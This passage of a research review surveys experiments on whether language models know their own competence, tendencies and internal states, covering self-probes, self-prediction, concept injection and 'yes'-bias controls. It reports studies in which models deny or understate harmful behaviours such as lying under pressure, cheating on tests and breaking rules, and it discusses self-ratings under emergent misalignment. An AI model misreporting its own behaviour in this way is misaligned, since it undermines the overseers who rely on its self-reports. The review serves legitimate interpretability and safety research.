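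The self-probes' lead is still evidence of private information. The handicap can produce a lead only if the other model's activations contain signs of its own success that the target's activations lack, and those signs would themselves be private. But because of the handicap, the lead doesn't measure how much private information would help on ordinary questions. A cleaner test would train one probe on the other model's activations and another on both models' activations together, then compare the two probes on all questions.

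### Reconciling the two results

Neither group found a consistent self-advantage on complete test sets, where a small private signal would be hard to detect. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of questions. If a self-predictor is right on 55% of those, an outside predictor is right on 50%, and the two do equally well on the rest, their overall accuracy differs by 0.20 × 5, or one percentage point. The two runs in which Qwen2.5-7B predicted itself differed by almost that much, with accuracies of 72.8% and 73.7%.

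MMLU also mixes factual recall with calculation, which would dilute any advantage that self-assessment has only on recall. Xiao and colleagues' experiments are therefore good evidence that a strong outside model with a record of past answers can replace self-assessment for most purposes, but weak evidence that models have no private information about their own competence.

Results from Seo and colleagues fit this reading. On HotpotQA, a probe on LLaMA-3-8B's own activations scored 0.12 higher than a small text encoder. The gap grew to 0.18 after the researchers removed questions with only two possible answers.

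### Why recall and calculation might differ

Whether a model can recall a fact depends on what was in its training data and what its weights retained. Two equally good models may recall different Hanseatic treaties, and it is impossible to tell from a question about a treaty which model can recall it.

The model also begins recalling information while it reads the prompt. In the account that Cheang and colleagues build on, early layers assemble information about a name, middle layers pass it to the end of the prompt, and upper layers pick out the requested detail. The self-probe's advantage appears at roughly the layers where this transfer happens. The activations may therefore show, before the model writes a word, whether retrieval has worked, although nobody has yet confirmed this by intervening on the signal.

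Much of the information that predicts whether a model will recall a fact is available to outsiders, so a model's private information can help predict only what remains. Cheang and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 52% of questions about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views and 5% of those about the subjects with the fewest, so an outsider can predict a lot from how well known a subject is. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, probes on the target model kept between 54% and 75% of their margin over chance.

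The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which any competent model can read. In the MATH dataset, words such as "eigenvalue" reveal an advanced topic, and names and nouns alone preserved 76% of the margin. On GSM1K, they preserved none of it, because a phrase such as "savings account" doesn't indicate how many steps a problem needs.

Timing probably matters too, because the researchers recorded the activations before the models began to write, and the models could then write up to 2,048 tokens on a mathematics problem but only 32 on a factual question. A private signal could still develop as a model works on a problem.

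Researchers could test this explanation by fine-tuning two copies of one model on different sets of invented facts. The copies would share nearly all their other knowledge, and the questions would contain no clue about which copy had learned which fact. If the explanation is right, self-probes should have a clear advantage on the invented facts and none on arithmetic.

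## Can models describe how they behave?

A model's *tendencies* are the ways it usually behaves when it could respond in several ways. For example, it might tend to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Someone who knows a subject can often predict whether a model will answer a question about it correctly, but many tests of tendencies use questions that have no right answer. Knowing history doesn't help anyone predict whether the history model will say "Lübeck" or "Hamburg" when asked to name a port. Tests of tendencies might therefore reveal self-knowledge more clearly than tests of competence.

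### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about their responses to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were given the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They also asked whether a model would give an even number or choose the option that makes more money. They asked about a property of the response because a model could produce the response itself just by ignoring the question around the prompt. They did not let the models write out reasoning first.

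The main experiment compared how well a model predicts its own responses with how well another model predicts them, as in the tests of correctness above. For example, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own responses and GPT-4o to predict Llama's, using the same number of examples. They tested both on six datasets that neither had seen in training, then reversed the roles.

Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the gap. More data would probably not have closed it, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. The models needed training to predict themselves this well. Before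 training, GPT-4o scored only 32.6% on itself, little better than always giving the most common answer.

The models also learned more about themselves than the training examples contained. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, so the second character is "a" 70% of the time. Training taught the models to predict only the most likely character, yet the average error in Llama's predictions of how often it would produce each character fell from 23.0 to 8.7, compared with 21.3 after training to predict another model.

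The researchers then fine-tuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. None of these examples included questions about the model itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

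The advantage disappeared on harder questions. Models did no better than always giving the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story or the length of their response. Llama scored 74.5% at predicting whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", and GPT-4o scored 76.5% at predicting the same thing about Llama.

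Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, computing the response internally and then extracting the property. This would explain the failures, because a model can compute its next word, but not a whole film review, in one pass through its layers. It would also make the ability less useful in practice, since anyone with access to the model can run the prompt and read the response.

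### Habits that training only demonstrated

In 2025, Betley and colleagues tested whether models could describe their broader tendencies. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large prize to a smaller certain one, without ever describing the behaviour. In an example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained this way answered "Risk-seeking" when asked how it chooses between lotteries. Models trained to write insecure code likewise described their code as insecure.

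Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments on open models. All the replies from a risk-trained Gemma model described its tendency correctly, as did 85% of the replies from a Qwen model trained to write insecure code. For another Gemma model, which learned to manipulate a user into saying a secret word, 66% of replies were correct when the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

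A very small change to the network was enough. The researchers left its original weights $W$ alone and trained two vectors, $a$ and $b$, in a single layer. For an input $x$, the layer's output becomes

$$h = Wx + \alpha\,(a \cdot x)\,b,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Since $a \cdot x$ is a single number, training can only move the output along the direction $b$. Simply adding a fixed vector to the activations worked about as well.

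*Emergent Introspective Awareness* presents a similar result as a sign that models know their tendencies partly by introspection. A simpler explanation is that a vector that makes the idea of risk more prominent could lead a model both to choose the lottery and to say "risk" when asked what it prefers, without detecting anything about its own choices. The report would be true and have the same cause as the behaviour, but the model would not need to represent the behaviour as its own.

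A fixed direction should also work less well for a behaviour that appears only in some circumstances. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of self-awareness is weaker when a behaviour depends on a trigger.

These self-descriptions do change when later training changes the behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff studied *emergent misalignment* in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training on bad examples, such as wrong trivia answers, makes a model harmful more generally. GPT-4.1 models with this problem rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself. After further training reversed the problem, their ratings fell.

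### Reporting the weights behind a decision

A model might guess that it is "risk-seeking", but it is much harder to guess an arbitrary set of numbers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character cared about five attributes, with a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and 100 for each. The right choice was the option $x$ with the higher score:

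$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i.$$

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and 40 for natural light, and two flats differ only in these. One flat has values of 0.9 and 0.5, which contribute −72 + 20 = −52 to its score. The other has 0.2 and 0.3, which contribute −16 + 12 = −4, so Macbeth chooses the darker flat with the lower ceiling. The models were given 50 choices for each character but never the weights.

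The researchers then used a new set of choices to estimate the weights the models were using, and asked the models in separate conversations to state them. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not seen the characters' choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats explains almost none of the result. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved the models' reports about new characters, whose weights the researchers had not set.

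It is doubtful that this is privileged access. Binder and colleagues do not count facts that an observer could derive from the training data, and an observer could estimate Macbeth's weights by regression on the same 50 choices. The model may also have learned facts about Macbeth as it might about a real person. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models examined their own internal processes, and Singh and colleagues note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens.

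The experiment still bears on Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's older argument that a network's knowledge is available only to the procedure that uses it. Models trained only to make choices could partly describe what governed those choices.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, followed this ability as it developed in Qwen3-32B. At an early checkpoint, the weights behind the model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights it was using at only about 0.25. By a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report its weights. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their weights accurately. Qwen3-32B learned to make the choices before it could accurately describe how it made them,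 as in Karmiloff-Smith's theory.

The researchers also found a likely reason. As training continued, information about the preferences moved to earlier layers, so the layers that put information into words could presumably use it. A 14-billion-weight model could not report its preferences when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but it reported them much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. The components that mattered for choosing and for reporting also overlapped more in models that reported accurately (a similarity of 0.34) than in those that did not (0.08). This suggests that accurate reports used the same stored information as the choices.

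### Would a near-copy do as well?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for self-knowledge in 21 open models without fine-tuning them. They measured each model's preference between two sentences, $S_1$ and $S_2$, directly from the probabilities it gave them:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English. If the model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match another model's.

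However, a model's answers also match the probabilities of similar models, and every model is most similar to itself. The researchers therefore included near-copies, such as versions of one OLMo model trained from different random starting points, and estimated how much of the match came from similarity alone. The correlation between answers and probabilities rose with similarity but never exceeded 0.25. After the researchers accounted for similarity, models' answers matched their own probabilities no better than those of other models. The same was true when models chose the next word of a text, even when the text was nonsense and neither word was correct.

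Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues' result may partly reflect how similar the predicting model is to the model it predicts, since GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways. The changed-behaviour test does not rule this out, because the changed model is more similar to itself than to its earlier version.

But a comparison with near-copies is a very strict test. The OLMo versions had such similar preferences that privileged access could hardly have made a difference. If Llama predicts its own response by computing it, it uses information that GPT-4o lacks, even if a near-copy of Llama could compute it too.

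### Descriptions that fit any assistant

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in ways that matter more to users, such as lying under pressure, discriminating, cheating on tests and breaking rules. They used nine evaluations and nine models, three of which they also tested with reasoning switched on. Each evaluation covered many conditions. In one, the conditions were exam subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. A model's score was the correlation between its predicted rates and the measured rates.

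| Who made the prediction, and from what | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, from its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions | 0.28 |
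| Other models about themselves, from the same questions, averaged | 0.35 |
| No prediction: the average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is too small to show that the general question works better than asking the model about itself, only that it works about as well. The 0.35 is not directly comparable, because averaging several predictions removes some of their errors. In a fairer comparison, each model's predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

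A test like this can reveal self-knowledge only where models behave differently. If other models' average behaviour correlates with the target's at $r$, and measurement noise limits any correlation to $c$, the share of behaviour specific to the target is at most about

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2.$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $c = 0.9$, this is about 21%. In the real data it ranged from about 4% for success on exam questions, where models find the same subjects hard, to about 97% on tests of how agents follow policies. The failure on the agent tests therefore looks more damaging, although the models in those tests saw only the start of each task and had to predict a long interaction.

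The models also predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves when they saw only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the questions. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

The correlation of 0.04 is very low partly because models denied behaviours they show. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to a user in any subject, and a constant prediction counts as zero correlation. When models had to say which of two situations was more likely to produce a behaviour, the correlation rose to 0.22. Blandfort and Pawar could not fully determine whether models didn't know how they behave or misreported it. Frontier models were no better than smaller ones at describing themselves,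 although the data do not rule out a small improvement.

### Explanations that help an observer

A model might not know how often it does something but still be able to explain a particular decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such explanations help an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar but older patient, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation provides, using the same calculation as Ashuach and colleagues' figure for self-probes. If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it provides 9 of the 30 points available, or 30%. Across the 18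 models tested, explanations provided between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement.

But any sensible explanation might help, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and up to 4.3 for GPT-5. Some of this advantage may come from reasoning that a model wrote before answering and could read back. The Gemma 3 models don't reason in this way, so it can't explain their 1.7-point advantage.

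The advantage is real but small, since the outsiders' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the models' own. Mayne and colleagues also did not compare models with near-copies. If a model has learned a general link between age and heart disease, that link could shape both its explanation and its next answer, and a near-copy would probably share it.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were worse than none, leading all five observers to predict wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve.

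### Why the results differ

The experiments asked models for different kinds of knowledge and compared them with different outsiders.

| Experiment | Fine-tuning | What the model described | Comparison | Advantage of the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | On its own responses | One short response | Another model with the same training examples | Large |
| Plunkett and colleagues | On choices | Random decision weights | The same model before training | Large |
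| Song and colleagues | None | Preferences between sentences or words | Other models, adjusted for similarity | None |
| Blandfort and Pawar | None | Rates of behaviour in many situations | The same question about AI in general | None |
| Mayne and colleagues | None | The reasons for one decision | Explanations from other families | Small |

The most important difference is probably between describing a single response and describing how often a behavior occurs. Blandfort and Pawar point out that when a model processes one prompt, its activations contain the response it is about to give, so fine-tuning can teach it to report a property of that response. How often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations is not present in any single pass, because that rate follows from the weights, which the model cannot read. They tested this by fine-tuning four models and found that training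 on single prompts improved predictions about single prompts but not about general tendencies.

It also matters whether the tendency is arbitrary. Nobody can guess Macbeth's random weights from general knowledge, so an accurate report must come from what the model learned in training. Most assistants are trained similarly, so a model that has read a lot about AI can predict much of their shared behaviour, including its own, without self-knowledge. But researchers who install an arbitrary tendency also train it intensively, and Atkinson and colleagues' results suggest that this can make the information available for the model to report. Ordinary training may not do this for most habits.

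Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models predicted themselves somewhat better than other models did, even without being fine-tuned to do so (p = 0.021). Their tasks included predicting a particular word of a response and working out which of several similar questions had produced a given response. They chose open-ended tasks on which models tend to respond differently from one another, which makes self-knowledge easier to detect. But they did not adjust for similarity between models, so Song and colleagues' objection applies here too.

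### How well recent models do

In a broader benchmark, Zeng and colleagues asked 18 models nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, including whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer and how often their code would have a certain feature. A skill score of 0 means that a model did no better than a rule based on its overall behaviour, and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best average score, 0.147. More capable models did not consistently score higher.

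Zeng and colleagues give examples of strong models failing to predict their own answers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school mathematics problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Both had predicted that the statement would not change their answer.

Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake. Its prompt asked how many hours a jigsaw puzzle would take and told it to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Opus 4.7 predicted that removing this instruction would change its answer more than removing any other part of the prompt. That was a sensible guess about how an obedient assistant would behave, but Opus 4.7 had ignored the instruction in all five attempts, and removing it changed nothing. Removing the request for an answer in hours changed the answer every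 time.

Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train five models from three families on questions of this kind. All five models' average scores improved, and some of the improvement carried over to kinds of question they had not practised. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its past behaviour can also change that behaviour, so that the model partly describes its earlier self. This mattered little in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, where measuring the behaviour again during training made no significant difference. The trained models were not consistently better than other models at predicting their own behaviour. When estimating how often an edit would change a model's answers, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B predicted themselves better than other models did, but a trained Qwen model predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself.

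## Can models detect their own internal states?

A model that describes its behaviour correctly may only be drawing on general information about AI systems in its training data. Researchers can rule this out by altering the model's activations without changing the prompt, then checking whether its reports about itself change. If they do, the altered activations caused the change. Some models report such alterations, though usually in a minority of trials, and researchers disagree about what the reports are based on.

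### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the best-known test of this kind, *concept injection*, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and save its activations at one layer just before it replies. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The difference is a vector that represents bread.
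2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in half of the trials. Then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. In the injection trials, add a multiple of the vector to the activations at that layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.
4. Count how often the model reports an injection, how often it names the right concept, and how often it reports an injection when there was none.

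If $a_c$ is the activation vector for the concept, $\bar{a}$ the average for other words, $h$ the activations during the test and $\alpha$ the strength of the injection, then

$$v_c = a_c - \bar{a}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_c.$$

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers. If the activations are (5, 2) for bread and average (3, 1) for other words, the bread vector is (2, 1). Injecting it at strength 2 changes activations of (4, 4) to (8, 6).

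Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write about bread, and the model could then infer from its own unprompted words that something is wrong. With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of the released Claude models falsely reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

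Weak injections usually went undetected, and strong ones made the replies incoherent. Sometimes an injected concept affected the reply without being detected. After an injection of "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Opus 4.1 also used its earlier activations when nobody had mentioned injections. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" where it made no sense in one of the model's replies, and in the next turn the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the bread vector into the activations before that word, the model said it had meant to write it. The text was the same both times, so the model's judgement depended on its activations.

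### Is it only a bias towards "yes"?

Injection might simply make a model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose right answer was "no". It did not say "yes" more often. *Introspection or entropy?* argues that counting answers can miss a bias, and measures the log-odds instead:

$$\ell = \log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}.$$

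Suppose injection adds 4 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. For a question that starts at −10, such as whether the Earth is flat, the chance of "yes" rises from 0.005% to only 0.25%, so the likely answer is still "no". For a question that starts at −2, the same bias raises the chance of "yes" from 12% to 88%, so the likely answer changes to "yes".

In 14 open models, injection shifted the log-odds for the detection question and for factual questions by almost the same amount, with an average difference of 0.01. However, the difference was 4.1 in one small Qwen model and −2.8 in a larger one. Injection mostly pushed confident answers towards uncertainty, whether they were initially "yes" or "no". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that a general bias towards "yes" explained the entire effect in Llama-3.1-8B.

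Asking models where an injection occurred, rather than whether one did, avoids this problem. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to identify which of ten positions in a text contained the injection. Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights all beat the 10% expected from guessing. However, the researchers first selected the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the result may not hold for concepts in general.

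In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an earlier part of the conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the question. They had fixed the text of that earlier part in advance, so the transcript was identical with and without the injection, and any difference in the answer had to come from stored activations.

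By default, injecting a concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier activations, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" to the detection question by only 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. Injection also hardly changed the probability of "yes" on obvious factual questions, but this control is less informative because such questions can hide a bias.

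The model could also partly identify the concept. It chose from a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts, so a tendency to write the concept's name would not have helped it pick the right number. With the same document in the prompt, its choices carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$. It almost never identified "bread" and almost always identified "programming", though it chose "programming" in 43% of all trials.

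The results depended heavily on the prompt. In Llama-3.3-70B, the helpful document raised the false-alarm rate to 97%. Qwen did well without any document when asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that a model could answer this question from the direct effect of the concept, without detecting the change to its activations.

### Detecting that something happened, but not what

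In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Among coherent replies, Qwen3-235B reported up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B up to 32%. Neither model gave a false alarm in the trials without injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept in at most 14% of trials, and Llama in at most 13%.

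The wrong guesses were rarely related to the injected concept. About 75% of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "law" when the injected concept was "justice".

The researchers also made the model say the concept's name before the test, which raised correct identifications in Qwen by up to 18 points but detections by at most 11. They conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it was, and that correct guesses occur because steering makes the models more likely to talk about the injected concept. If so, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment shows that the effects of steering persist after it stops, but not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues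 accept this limit.

Some of the detections were also doubtful. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" just as often when asked whether another model had received an injection. At one of the better layers, the injected model answered "yes" in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it answered "yes" to either of these questions, so a bias towards "yes" explains only some of its reports at that layer.

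An independent attempt to replicate Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B failed in all 400 injection trials. This may be because it used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model, or because of the choice of layer. It injected the concepts at layer 84 of 126, about two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth that had worked best in Claude. Lederman and Mahowald got their best Llama results at layer 30, and at layer 80 the model named the right concept only 0.7% of the time. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes.

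### How a model detects an injection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the cause of these reports inside Gemma 3 27B. They broke its activity into separate features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and found two groups that affect whether the model reports an injection. *Gate* features in later layers promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. *Evidence carriers* in earlier layers become more active as an injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers respond to different injected vectors, and no small group of them is essential.

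The researchers tested this account by intervening on the gates. When they injected concepts but reset the most important gates to their normal activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed activity into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25% of trials.

These results also count against the simplest form of "yes" bias, in which a single direction in the activations produces the answer. If one direction alone were responsible, a vector and its exact opposite could not both trigger detection. The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors in one direction and then in the other. In 23% of pairs, both injections triggered detection.

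The ability to detect an injection seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, the ability first appeared after direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. The training examples did not have to come from any particular subject area.

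But some of this training seems to suppress detection. When the researchers removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, Gemma reported far more injections. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse. The table compares the open models.

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, best layer for each measure | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
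| Llama 3.1 405B, layer 30 | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, moderate strength | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

### Unusual prompts and altered activations

In Lindsey's test, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials in which they left the activations alone but began the prompt by telling the model it was obsessed with some concept.

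Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B did well on the original test, raising few false alarms and detecting a fair number of injections. But they often classified the new prompts as injections too. When the researchers added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama performed near chance, usually choosing "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

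Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that a strange prompt also changes a model's activations, so the model may detect a real change and misjudge its cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, but they claim that models' reports do not specifically track interventions on activations. They could not test the Claude models, which did well on a related task. Lindsey injected a concept while a Claude model read an unrelated sentence, and the model could both repeat the sentence and name the concept at rates well above chance.

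### Labels that the input gives away

Researchers have also asked models to report measurements of their own activations. In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues showed models sentences about right and wrong actions, each with a label that a probe had computed from the model's activations. The models could then predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues suspected that the models were just judging the sentences rather than detecting their own activations. They trained a new probe on randomly shuffled moral labels, so that its output no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. When the models had to predict this probe's labels, their accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

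Ji-An and colleagues also used labels based on the main directions along which the activations varied. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the words' representations before any layer of the network had processed them, and it matched or beat the models.

They found the same problem in work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicts between a fact the model remembers, such as Paris being the capital of France, and a false claim in the prompt, such as the capital being Rome. The models had to predict which of three levels described the internal strength of the remembered fact. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time, while a classifier given only the representations of "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%.

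These controls show that the models could have succeeded without access to their activations, but not that they lack such access. A model might be able to report a direction that affects its behaviour even if it can't report an arbitrary one that it never uses.

### Can a model tell its own temperature?

A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and a sampling procedure then picks one at random. The *temperature* $T$ controls how strongly it favours high scores:

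$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 67% and 33% at a temperature of 2, and about 94% and 6% at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures therefore produce more surprising text.

In 2025, Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. This fits their lightweight definition of introspection, which requires a report to be accurate and causally connected to the state it describes. Song, Lederman and colleagues objected in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that an outsider could also identify the temperature by reading the sentence.

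*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence for this objection. The model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting, when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, and a low temperature when it asked for a "factual" one. A different model, given the same prompt and sentence, could infer the temperature at least as accurately.

Temperature is an awkward test because the sampling procedure applies it after the network has computed its scores. The network can infer the temperature only from the sampled tokens. It could still do this better than a reader by comparing those tokens with the probabilities it had given them, but these results provide no evidence that models do so.

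### Neurofeedback

In human neurofeedback, people see a score computed from their brain activity and try to raise it without knowing what it measures. Ji-An and colleagues reported that language models could control their activations in a similar experiment. But the models could succeed by writing a morally good sentence, since the examples in the prompt showed which sentences got which label.

Aoki and colleagues removed this shortcut by telling models to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100, which a probe computed from its activations. The probe measured a property such as positive sentiment. A reader of the conversation could not tell which property the model had to change, but the model could in principle discover it from its activations.

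The score rewarded positive activations in some sessions and negative ones in others, and was random in the rest. If a model can control its activations, they should end up more positive in the first kind of session than in the second. The researchers tested 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure, and found a significant difference in the expected direction in 45. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of these, and all the effects were small. In one set of sessions, the activations became more positive even with random scores, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading.

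A model might also fail because it can't work out from a series of numbers what to change, even if it has access to the relevant state. Opus 4.1 did alter its activations when Lindsey told it to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, but the prompt named the target, so the result doesn't show privileged access either.

### Does detection require an inner monitor?

Singh and colleagues direct their criticism at a strong notion of introspection, a dedicated capacity to inspect one's own states. They acknowledge that the researchers they criticise define introspection by what a model can do. Lindsey does require that a model's report derive from a representation of the state as its own, but says he has only indirect evidence of this.

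A functional capacity to detect internal states need not involve a separate monitor. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that an injected representation persists and that later processing uses it to answer a question. Some philosophers also explain much of human self-knowledge without a monitor. On one view, people find out whether they believe it is raining by considering whether it is raining, not by examining their beliefs.

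This is a good reply to the demand for second-order representation, and a developer who wants a warning may not care how the model produces it. But a functional claim still has to match what the model can do. If a model reports an injection whenever a prompt is strange, a developer can't use its reports to determine whether someone has altered its activations.

### From unusual states to competence

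Reliably detecting unusual internal states would not be enough for a model to judge its own competence. Suppose a researcher injects "bread" while the history model answers a question about Napoleon. The model might detect the injection and still answer correctly. Cheang and colleagues found that errors based on strong but false associations look much like correct recall, so the model might also give the wrong birthplace for a famous king with nothing unusual in its activations.

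To judge its competence from such a detector, the model would also need to know how often it answers correctly with and without an alarm. Suppose it answers 100 questions, 50 of them under injection, and that injection reduces its accuracy from 70% to 40%. If it detects 20% of the injections and gives no false alarms, it raises 10 alarms and answers 4 of those questions correctly. It answers 51 of the other 90 correctly, or about 57%. Its overall accuracy is 55%, so the model learns almost nothing from the absence of an alarm about whether an answer is right.

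In the concept injection experiments, researchers asked models about injected thoughts, not about their chances of success. To test whether a model can use what it detects to judge its competence, researchers could inject concepts while it answers questions and ask how confident it is in each answer. If it can, its confidence should fall when the injection causes a mistake and stay high when the answer is still right.

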